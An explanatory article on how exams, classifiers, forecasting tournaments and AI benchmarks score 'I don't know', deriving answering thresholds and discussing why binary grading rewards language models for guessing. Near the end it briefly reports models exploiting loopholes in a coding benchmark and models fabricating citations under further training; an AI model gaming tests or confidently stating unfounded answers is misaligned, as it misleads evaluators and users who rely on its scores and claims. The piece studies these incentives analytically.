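# Scoring "I don't know": how tests, classifiers and forecasting tournaments reward guessing or abstaining

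## How a scoring rule sets the value of "I don't know"

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to an answer or forecast by comparing it with the truth. Scoring rules are used by exam boards, builders of AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for AI systems), engineers who build automatic classifiers, and organisers of forecasting tournaments. They all have to decide how to score abstention, which means not giving an answer, whether by saying "I don't know", leaving a blank, skipping a question or handing a case back to a human. The points for abstaining, compared with those for right and wrong answers, determine whether an unsure test-taker does better by guessing or abstaining.

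Suppose an exam asks for the year in which a treaty took effect, and a candidate has a year in mind that she thinks is 30% likely to be right. Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, so writing the year down has an expected score of 0.30. A blank scores 0, so she should answer, even if she is only 3% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best reply under binary grading. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, her expected score at 30% confidence is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.80. A blank still scores 0, so it is now much the better choice, although she knows as much about the treaty as before.

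### The break-even probability

Let a correct answer earn *a* points, a wrong one *b* and an abstention *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the answer is correct. Answering earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and abstaining earns *c* for certain. Answering is therefore better when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *c*.

Subtracting *b* from both sides leaves *p*(*a* − *b*) > *c* − *b*. Since a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, dividing by *a* − *b* keeps the direction of the inequality:

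*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, *t*. It shows where the score for an abstention falls between the scores for a wrong answer and a right one. If an abstention scores the same as an error, *t* is 0 and every guess is worth making. If it scores three quarters of the way from wrong to right, *t* is 0.75 and the test-taker needs to be more than 75% sure for answering to be worthwhile. If it scores less than an error, *t* is negative and even an answer known to be wrong scores higher than a blank.

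Many rules award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and vary only the error penalty, *L*, the number of points a wrong answer loses. The threshold then simplifies to *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Four values of *L* give the following results for the candidate who is 30% sure.

| Error penalty *L* | Answering threshold *t* | Expected score if she answers | Score if she abstains | Better choice |
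|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0% | 0.30 | 0 | answer |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.07 | 0 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0 | abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0 | abstain |

The penalty can also be read as odds: at *L* = 3, three correct answers pay for one error.

All this assumes that the candidate wants the highest expected score. A student who needs one more point to pass and has one question left should guess even at a penalty of 3, because a 30% chance of passing is better than none. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, described a similar distortion on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its tournaments paid the top few entrants, which gave people a reason to misstate their probabilities to finish among them.

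### Penalties and rewards are the same incentive

An examiner who dislikes negative marks can get the same behaviour by giving partial credit for abstentions. In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *t* for an abstention. The break-even formula gives (*t* − 0)/(1 − 0) = *t*, so a reward of 0.75 for "I don't know" creates the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for a mistake. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this version into the one with negative marks. A correct answer stays at 1, an abstention moves to 0, and an error moves to −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*.

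The conversion changes no decision because it treats both options alike. Subtracting a constant lowers the expected score of answering and of abstaining by the same amount, and dividing by a positive number stretches both by the same factor. Whichever was higher stays higher. A third version, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use, gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for an abstention. Here are all three at a threshold of 75%, again for the candidate who is 30% sure:

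| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Expected score if she answers | Difference from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Reward of 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The decision is the same in each row, but the size of the loss differs, so published averages from different versions need converting before they can be compared. At a threshold of 90%, a perfect test-taker scores a full point per question more than a blank sheet on the penalty scale, but only 0.1 more on the reward scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives results on both scales for this reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the 2026 article, mistakenly pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, where its own formula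 gives 3.

Experiments are needed to tell whether people or language models treat the versions alike. Kalai and colleagues preferred rewards because they found them simpler to understand, and performance appeared similar in a small side experiment with penalties.

### Measuring answers and abstentions

When test-takers can abstain, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often they answer or how reliable their answers are. Coverage is the share of questions that a test-taker answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct; many papers report its complement, selective risk. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI language models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered, so its coverage was 36.8% and its selective accuracy was 16.0/36.8, or about 43%. The other model, o4-mini, got 20.6%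 right and 76.8% wrong, so its coverage was 97.4% and its selective accuracy was about 21%. Binary grading ranks o4-mini higher because it got more questions right overall.

For the reward version of the rule, Moon states that the gain over a blank sheet equals coverage × (selective accuracy − *t*). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-5-mini's gain is 0.368 × (0.435 − 0.5), or −0.02 per question, and o4-mini's is −0.28. Both would have scored higher by leaving every question blank, though GPT-5-mini only slightly. A test-taker whose selective accuracy exceeds *t* gains overall, but it may still be answering some questions on which its chance of being right is below *t*, and skipping those would raise its score further.

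The threshold helps only someone who can estimate *p* reliably. This requires calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced 30%, and likewise for every other figure. A poorly calibrated candidate who feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time will answer under a penalty of 3, since 80% clears the threshold, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average. Good calibration does not imply knowledge, however. A forecaster who announces 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated, but her forecasts are little help in choosing a day for a picnic. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a language model that answers every question wrongly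 has no calibration error if it attaches 0% confidence to each answer.

An examiner can ask for *p* directly and score the number, instead of inferring *p* from a decision to answer. The scoring rule then has to reward honesty, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a natural rule that doesn't. Under that rule, the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If forecasters are asked for the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, someone who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% scores 0.80. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, define a proper scoring rule as one under which a forecaster's expected score is strictly highest when she reports her true beliefs. They add that multiplying such a rule by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves it proper, for the same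 reason that rescaling doesn't change the answering threshold.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the candidate with the treaty believes her year has a 30% chance of being right and states "30%", she scores 0.7² = 0.49 if it is right and 0.3² = 0.09 if it is wrong, so her expected score is 0.21. It would be 0.25 if she stated 50% and 0.30 if she stated 0%. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better and 0 is the maximum. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

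The logarithmic and Brier scores are both proper, but the logarithmic score punishes misplaced certainty more harshly. Metaculus points out that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by a further 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Neyman and Roughgarden treat an organiser's choice between the two as a value judgement about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are very different probabilities, which favours the logarithmic score, or nearly the same, which favours the Brier score.

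Scores for forecasts are closely related to scores for answering or abstaining. A person who states a 30% chance of being right has implied a decision at every threshold *t*, which is to answer if *t* is below 0.30 and abstain if it is above. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of these threshold scores, so choosing one means giving weight to all thresholds, whereas choosing an error penalty means picking a single threshold. The Brier score comes from weighting all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally. If a right answer earns 1 − *t* points, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −*t*, someone who states *p* averages *p* − *p*²/2 if right and −*p*²/2 if wrong. At 30%, these values are 0.255 and −0.045. Each is half the difference between the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the Brier score. The forecaster can't control the outcome, so only the Brier part affects what she should say.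 The logarithmic score is also a mixture of threshold scores, but with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

### Who responds to the incentive

In an exam, the same person reads the instructions and decides whether to guess. Kalai and colleagues list tests that have deducted points for errors under openly stated rules, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT. The three settings below divide these two roles differently.

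On a benchmark the test-taker is a language model, and usually nobody tells it the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions count, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before they answer, deducts four points for an error, which sets the threshold at 80%. But it sends the products only the questions and applies the penalty afterwards, so the products can't adjust to the penalty and the score describes how they abstain as shipped. Developers can adjust, and Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence the choice of training data, architectures and algorithms, and finally which model to release. A developer who chose between the two OpenAI models by SimpleQA accuracy would take o4-mini, which scores 4.6 points higher but makes nearly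 four times as many errors. An open rubric lets the model itself respond to the penalty, though Moon found that small open models barely changed their behaviour when the stated threshold rose.

A classifier with a reject option sorts cases into categories and passes the doubtful ones to someone else. In this field, the principle of answering only above a penalty-based threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a typical system, which computes a confidence score from the balance of supporting and contradicting evidence and abstains when the score falls below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and is meant to lower the error rate among the remaining answers, with no retraining. An engineer can therefore respond to the scoring rule by moving the cut-off, but she cannot simply set it to *t*, because a score of 0.8 need not mean an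 80% chance of being right. Someone has to check the scores against outcomes first. The rule can also shape training. Terven and colleagues used their answer-or-abstain score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that received higher rewards. They caution that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being correct.

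In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities for future events and can abstain by skipping a question. Many tournaments use a relative score, which is a forecaster's score on a question minus the crowd's score on the same question. If a forecaster said 80%, the crowd said 60%, and the event happens, her relative score under the logarithmic rule is −0.22 − (−0.51) = +0.29. Metaculus's current tournament ranking adds up relative scores, measured against the other forecasters, and counts a skipped question as 0. This gives forecasters an incentive that affects both which questions they forecast and what probabilities they state.

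### Two separate problems

The break-even formula assumes a fixed question and a rule that sets the score for each reply. The test's designer has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is too low, people guess when a blank would have been better, and if it is too high, they withhold answers worth having.

Letting forecasters choose their questions creates a different problem, question-picking, in which they improve their scores by choosing what to answer, without knowing more. This can happen even when the scoring rule is proper and every probability is honest. For example, two perfectly calibrated forecasters with the same knowledge might each be 95% sure on ten easy questions and 60% sure on ten hard ones. The one who answers all twenty can expect an average Brier score of 0.14 (lower is better), while the one who answers only the easy ten can expect 0.05 and would appear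 far ahead in the published averages.

If a rule gives fixed points for abstaining, a skipped question is worth the same to everyone. If the score is an average over answered questions only, the value of skipping depends on the forecaster's record, because answering one more question improves her average only if her expected score on it is better than her average so far. The better her record, the more questions she benefits from skipping. Selective accuracy has the same weakness on a benchmark, because a model that answers only one of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and gets it right, scores 100%.

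## Checking whether a test rewards guessing

To find out whether a test rewards guessing, an auditor needs to know how the test scores abstentions and errors, and which number people publish and compare. The break-even formula gives the answering threshold from the scores for correct answers, errors and abstentions. If the threshold is 0 or lower, a test-taker never loses by answering. The published number matters because testers can keep careful records of abstentions that nobody looks at.

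The grader's instructions are a better guide to the scores than a general description of the test. Many tests have no rule for "I don't know", so the reply doesn't match the correct answer and scores 0, like any error. When a language model does the grading, it helps to give it some abstentions and some confident wrong answers to see what they earn. Kalai and colleagues point out that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, an error earns 0.05 on average and a blank earns 0, so the threshold is (0 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about −5%.

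Faulty answer keys have the same effect. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found an average error rate of 6.49% across questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. When the key is wrong, an incorrect answer that matches it earns a point, and a correct answer earns no more than an abstention.

SimpleQA's grader sorts replies into correct, incorrect and unanswered, which is enough to apply a penalty. Developers often report accuracy first, but Kalai and colleagues say SimpleQA wasn't meant to be used that way. Averaging across several tests can also dilute a penalty. Suppose a leaderboard (a public ranking of models) gives equal weight to ten tests, nine with binary grading and one with an error penalty of 1, and nothing in a question shows which test it comes from. The average penalty is 0.1, so the confidence threshold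 for answering is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, instead of the 50% that the tenth test's designer wanted. This is why Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding special tests for false answers will help much while the main tests stay the same.

### The proof that a blank is never the best reply

Under binary grading, the threshold is 0, which is enough to show that the test rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that even a test-taker who knows nothing has some answer with a higher expected score than leaving the question blank.

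They start from a question with a finite set of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives every reply either 0 or 1. It gives 0 to all abstentions and 1 to at least one other reply, which I'll call an answer here. The test-taker doesn't know which answers would earn the point, so her beliefs take the form of a probability distribution over possible graders. The proof has four steps:

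1. Every possible grader gives an abstention 0, so the expected score of abstaining is 0 whatever she believes.
2. Every possible grader gives 1 to at least one answer. She can therefore be certain that some answer would earn the point, even if she has no idea which.
3. The probability that at least one of several things is true is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If *g*(*r*) is the score for answer *r*, then adding up over all answers gives Σ Pr[*g*(*r*) = 1] ≥ Pr[*g*(*r*) = 1 for at least one *r*] = 1.
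4. A finite list of probabilities that add up to at least 1 must include one above 0. The answer with that probability has an expected score above 0, so it beats every abstention.

If there are *n* possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/*n*. Someone who is asked for a stranger's birthday and considers all 365 dates equally likely can expect about 0.0027 points (1/365) from guessing any of them. This is more than the zero points for a blank, but a penalty of 1/364 of a point per error would cancel the advantage.

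A guess beats a blank on average only if it has some chance of being right, because wrong answers and blanks both score 0. Ravikumar separates multiple-choice tests from tests where the model has to write a number or a program. On a multiple-choice question with four options, picking at random earns 0.25 on average, so guessing is strictly better than abstaining even for a model that can't read the question. When the model has to write the answer itself, a random reply will almost certainly score 0, and an attempt is better than abstaining only if the model has some idea of the solution.

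The proof depends on several assumptions. Abstentions must score 0, which they don't when "I don't know" is the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues cite BBQ, a test for social bias, in which one question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing from a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. At least one answer must also be able to earn the point. If a question has no acceptable answer, a guess and a blank both score 0. Finally, the test-taker must care only about her expected score, and not about the time it takes to answer or the harm her answer might do to someone who relies on it. The proof doesn't require her beliefs to be accurate.

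The proof also doesn't predict how a test-taker will behave. A language model that has never seen the scoring rule may abstain often, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks, drawn from four leaderboards, for binary grading. HELM Capabilities combines five existing benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard combines six, with three in common. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each have their own leaderboard.

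| Benchmark | What models have to do | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | answer multiple-choice questions | HELM and Open LLM | none |
| GPQA | answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | HELM and Open LLM | none |
| IFEval | write texts that follow detailed instructions | HELM and Open LLM | none intended |
| Omni-MATH | solve olympiad-level mathematics problems | HELM | none |
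| WildBench | reply to messages from real users | HELM | some |
| BIG-Bench Hard | solve 23 kinds of task with fixed answers | Open LLM | none |
| MATH, level 5 | solve competition mathematics problems | Open LLM | none |
| MuSR | reason in several steps | Open LLM | none |
| SWE-bench | fix 2,294 software problems | its own | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | its own | none |

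Only WildBench gives any credit for uncertainty, and even there a flawed answer may score higher than "I don't know". Language models grade its replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" seems to belong with the unhelpful replies. If an abstention gets 4, a flawed answer 5 and a good answer 9, the threshold is (4 − 5)/(9 − 5), or −25%, which is worse than binary grading. However, this is a reading of the instructions, and Kalai and colleagues don't report the marks abstentions actually received. A grader might also mark down an answer with a serious error as unhelpful.

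The verdict on the other nine is more secure because it follows from their formats. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, uses tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match answers, which leave no room for partial credit. IFEval also gives no credit for "I don't know", but this is weak evidence of how it scores doubt, because "I don't know" is hardly a sensible response to an instruction to write a 300-word summary without commas.

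Whether the ten evaluations are representative is a matter of judgement. Kalai and his co-author Edwin Zhang selected them as influential. In support, they note that Google reported results on several of them, or closely related ones, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2025 included six. But HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and its safety leaderboard includes BBQ, which rewards "I don't know" on many questions. The review therefore supports a claim about the most visible rankings, and a different selection from the same collection could have produced a different count.

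Kalai, Nachum and Zhang are current or former OpenAI employees, while the fourth author, Santosh Vempala, declares no competing interests. The OpenAI ties matter for the choice of benchmarks and the wider argument, because the company has an interest in an explanation that attributes its models' errors partly to other people's tests. They don't affect the proof, which anyone can check.

### How leaderboards treat abstention in 2026

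The review shows the leaderboards as they were in June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In September, Ravikumar wrote that the dominant benchmarks still give nothing for declining to answer, and named MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, sentence completion, programming and school mathematics. None of these is among the ten in the table, so the two reviews reach the same conclusion about different tests. But Ravikumar infers what the four benchmarks reward from their formats and doesn't survey current leaderboards. All four are also older tests and may no longer be dominant in 2026.

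Some newer rankings treat abstention separately. Ravikumar mentions an index by Jackson and colleagues that applies a fixed penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a factuality leaderboard that lists how often models hedge. Other scoring changes don't change the incentive to guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, reports that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis began giving zero to attempts that exploited loopholes in one coding test. A zero removes what the exploit gained, but a model that gets caught scores no lower than one that failed without exploiting a loophole. It helps to check a ranking's current scoring rule, since an audit of last year's version may no longer apply.

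### Two models, two rankings

When neither model saw a scoring rule, o4-mini answered about 200 more SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but made about 2,400 more errors. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether the headline figure is accuracy or the number of errors.

With an error penalty of *L*, a model's score per question is its share of correct answers minus *L* times its share of errors. GPT-5-mini scores 0.160 − 0.208*L* and o4-mini scores 0.206 − 0.768*L*. These scores are equal when 0.560*L* = 0.046, so *L* is about 0.08, and GPT-5-mini scores higher with any larger penalty.

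| Error penalty *L* | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0.160 | 0.206 | o4-mini |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.168 | o4-mini |
| 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.129 | GPT-5-mini |
| 0.25 | 0.108 | 0.014 | GPT-5-mini |
| 1 | −0.048 | −0.562 | GPT-5-mini |

A penalty of 0.08 corresponds to a threshold of under 8%. Someone who thinks a wrong answer does even a tenth as much harm as a right one does good should therefore prefer GPT-5-mini, at least on questions like these. At a penalty of 1, both models score lower than they would by answering nothing, so the ranking only shows which one does less harm.

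Kalai and colleagues tested whether o4-mini's higher accuracy meant that it knew more. They told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, with almost no abstentions from either. This reversed the original order, and in both conditions the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would easily explain (*P* < 0.01). The original lead of o4-mini came from its willingness to guess.

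Judging by the same figures, GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on the questions it was least likely to get right. When it was told to guess, its abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its errors by 55.9. If its accuracy on the questions it had already been answering stayed the same, it got about 9% of the additional ones right, compared with 43% of those it had answered unprompted. The extra answers would raise its score only if the penalty for an error were below about 0.10 (5.8/55.9).

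This comparison covers only one pair of models from one company on one set of obscure factual questions, so it doesn't show how often ranking by accuracy gives the wrong order. It does prove that this can happen with models people used.

### Whether scoring causes the guessing

A scoring rule can reward guessing without having caused it. Benchmarks cause guessing only if developers choose training methods or models by their benchmark scores, and those choices make the models guess more. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens throughout development, but their evidence is indirect. In an experiment with four leading models, a simple check for consistent answers reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. They don't document a developer doing this. GPT-5-mini fits the argument poorly, since OpenAI released it even though it left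 most SimpleQA questions unanswered.

Ravikumar distinguishes two ways a benchmark could affect how models behave. If developers use its questions for training, the score directly shapes how the model replies. If they use it only to compare finished models, the score affects which ones stay in use, and the effect depends on how much weight the score carries against cost, speed and everything else buyers care about. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that changing the reward for abstention in training can change how often models abstain, but this is evidence only for the first way.

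Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations, which they define as confident and plausible falsehoods, to pretraining, before any benchmark is involved. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that the model would produce some errors even if the text contained none, because generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which the model would misclassify statements in a balanced test of true and false ones. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, but it will seldom miss a country's capital, which appears many times. The result applies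 to models that are calibrated in a weak sense, as pretrained models tend to be. Later training can break that calibration and teach models to abstain, so the theorem doesn't explain why false answers persist.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) entirely rejects incentives as an explanation for hallucination. It argues that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has no knowledge or beliefs. On this view, a high probability for the next word is not confidence in a fact, so a better scoring rule has no miscalibrated belief to correct, and hallucination is a necessary result of the architecture.

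Evidence from inside the models counts against the practical part of this objection, whether or not machines have beliefs. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produced its first word, they measured how far its strongest tendency to begin an answer exceeded its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. This score was usually higher for answerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one scored higher about 81% of the time on average. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the network that favoured answering acted early, while parts that favoured abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision.

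So the models had information that a better decision rule could have used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on on these internal signals, which improved the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 percentage points. But their study doesn't show what caused the imbalance. Pretraining, accuracy scores and human preferences could each have produced the same pattern. Unanswerable questions also differ from SimpleQA's questions, which have answers that the model may not know.

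Human preference is the strongest alternative to the benchmark explanation. After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. If people like confident answers and rarely check them, the model learns to sound sure. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that this training can amplify overconfident language, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports DeVilling's similar diagnosis that it rewards making claims fluently over having good grounds for them.

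Naboulsi's study of invented citations partly tests this idea. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% for those with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the others. To imitate a careless judge, he also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It ranked the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

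Those results make it hard to blame fabricated citations on pretraining alone, but they don't show that a reward was responsible. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it didn't. He also concedes that the models may have learned to follow instructions, so that they give more sources, both real and invented, when asked for them. Deciding between these explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. If human raters are the main cause, models could keep guessing even if benchmarks adopted a perfect scoring rule.

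### Accuracy as a measure of knowledge

A defender of accuracy scoring can accept all this and still argue that the tests are meant to measure what a model knows, not how it behaves when unsure. School exams often work this way, and we don't usually conclude that a pupil who guesses in an exam will bluff at work.

The defence holds if all test-takers guess, because those who know more still score higher on average. Take a four-option test on which Anna knows 65% of the answers and Ben knows 60%. If Anna leaves the rest blank and Ben guesses, she scores 65% and he can expect 60% + 40%/4 = 70%. If both guess, Anna can expect about 74% and is ahead again. The ranking can be wrong when some people guess and others don't. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises the same issue for language models, where a change in accuracy under new incentives might reflect ability or only a different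 threshold for answering.

Anyone running a test of knowledge should therefore tell test-takers to answer every question, and publish coverage so that readers can see whether they did. Adding that instruction to SimpleQA moved GPT-5-mini from behind o4-mini to ahead of it. But the corrected figure doesn't show how a model behaves when a user asks a question without mentioning a scoring rule, which, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is how people normally ask. The original run, without the instruction, is more informative about that, as long as the reader looks at errors as well as accuracy.

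## Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer

A tester who wants to penalize wrong answers has to choose the size of the penalty. The break-even formula converts any penalty into an answering threshold, but the right penalty depends on how much wrong answers and abstentions harm the people who rely on the answers.

### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 rule, which Moon cites as an optimal way to reject doubtful cases, starts from costs. A correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*. If the most likely answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it costs *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p* on average. Rejecting the case costs *d* for certain, so rejection is cheaper when

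1 − *p* > *d*, or *p* < 1 − *d*.

The less likely answers need no separate check, because each of them would cost more on average than the most likely one.

*d* is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The answering threshold is 1 − *d*, and the matching error penalty is (1 − *d*)/*d*. Suppose a company pays £2 to have an employee review each case its software rejects. One program sorts customers' emails, and sending an email to the wrong department wastes £5 of staff time. Another reads handwritten prescriptions for a pharmacy, and a misread dose costs £400 on average in treatment and compensation.

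| | Sorting emails | Reading prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | £5 | £400 |
| Cost of a rejection | £2 | £2 |
| *d* | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Answering threshold | 60% | 99.5% |
| Error penalty *L* | 1.5 | 199 |
| Expected cost of answering when 90% sure | £0.50 | £40 |
| Better choice when 90% sure | answer | reject |

In practice, a rejection costs more than the employee's time. If the employee misreads 1% of the rejected prescriptions, each rejection costs £2 + 0.01 × £400 = £6, and the threshold falls to 98.5%. Rejections also cause delays, which matter more if a patient is waiting.

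Chow's rule also treats all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong in medicine. Let *q* be the probability that a patient is ill. Suppose missing the illness costs £10,000, a false alarm costs £500 and a referral to a specialist costs £50. Calling the patient healthy costs £10,000 × *q* on average, which is less than £50 only if *q* is below 0.5%. Calling the patient ill costs £500 × (1 − *q*), which is less than £50 only if *q* is above 90%. The program should refer everyone in between. Saying "healthy" requires 99.5% confidence but saying "ill" requires only 90%, so no single error penalty gives the right decisions.

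With *k* possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/*k*, so rejecting a case never saves anything if *d* is 1 − 1/*k* or more. The traditional penalty in multiple-choice exams makes *d* exactly 1 − 1/*k*.

### The correction for guessing in exams

Examiners who use formula scoring subtract a fraction of a candidate's wrong answers from the number of right ones. The usual fraction for questions with *k* options is 1/(*k* − 1), which makes a blind guess worth nothing. A random choice is right with probability 1/*k* and wrong with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, so its expected score is

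1/*k* − ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (1/(*k* − 1)) = 1/*k* − 1/*k* = 0.

The penalty *L* = 1/(*k* − 1) is 1/4 of a point with five options and 1/3 with four. Substituting it into *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) gives a threshold of 1/*k*, or 20% for five options. A candidate who rules out one of the five and guesses at random among the rest has a 25% chance of being right and gains 1/16 of a point on average. If she rules out three, she gains 3/8 of a point on average.

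The low threshold is deliberate. Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that candidates are instructed to leave a question blank only if they would be choosing blindly among all the options. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) show in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that answering is never worse than leaving a blank for a rational candidate who wants the highest expected score. Her best option has a probability of at least 1/*k* of being correct, and a higher one unless all the options seem equally likely. A blank would be the better choice for someone with a weak hunch only if the penalty exceeded 1/(*k* − 1).

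The fraction comes from assuming that candidates either know an answer or guess at random. A student who knows 25 of 40 five-option questions and guesses the other 15 can expect to get three of those guesses right and twelve wrong. Subtracting 12/4 from her 28 right answers gives 25, the number she knew. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". He still defended the penalty, because he found formula scoring clearly superior to counting right answers under a different assumption about guessing, which he wanted other researchers to test.

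Penalties can remove luck from scores by discouraging blind guessing. The number of correct answers in 15 blind guesses has a standard deviation of about 1.5, and a student who leaves those questions blank avoids that noise. If every candidate answers every question, however, the penalty doesn't change the ranking. With *n* questions of *k* options each and *R* right answers, the formula score is *R* − (*n* − *R*)/(*k* − 1), which always rises with *R*.

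### What people do when errors lose points

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) measured how often people skip questions and how much skipping lowers their scores. In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, 406 people answered 20 history questions adapted from practice tests for the SAT II, a set of American college admission exams. Each question had four options, and the penalty for a wrong answer was either zero or a quarter of a point. Even with the quarter-point penalty, a blind guess earned 1/16 of a point on average, so skipping always lowered the expected score.

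Without a penalty, all but one of the 102 participants answered every question. With the quarter-point penalty, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women skipped 2.84. Baldiga later asked everyone the same questions again without allowing them to skip. People got 39.1% of their skipped questions right, so each skip had lowered their scores by 0.391 − 0.609 × 0.25 = 0.239 points on average. Scores in the groups without a penalty didn't improve the second time, so the gain probably didn't come from having longer to think.

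Risk aversion is the obvious explanation. A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed result to a gamble with a somewhat higher average, and leaving a question blank guarantees zero points. Baldiga offered participants 20 gambles with the same payoffs as the questions, such as a 30% chance of winning a point and a 70% chance of losing a quarter of a point. This gamble is worth 0.125 points on average, but about 65% of men and 80% of women in the penalty groups turned it down. People who avoided risky gambles also skipped more questions.

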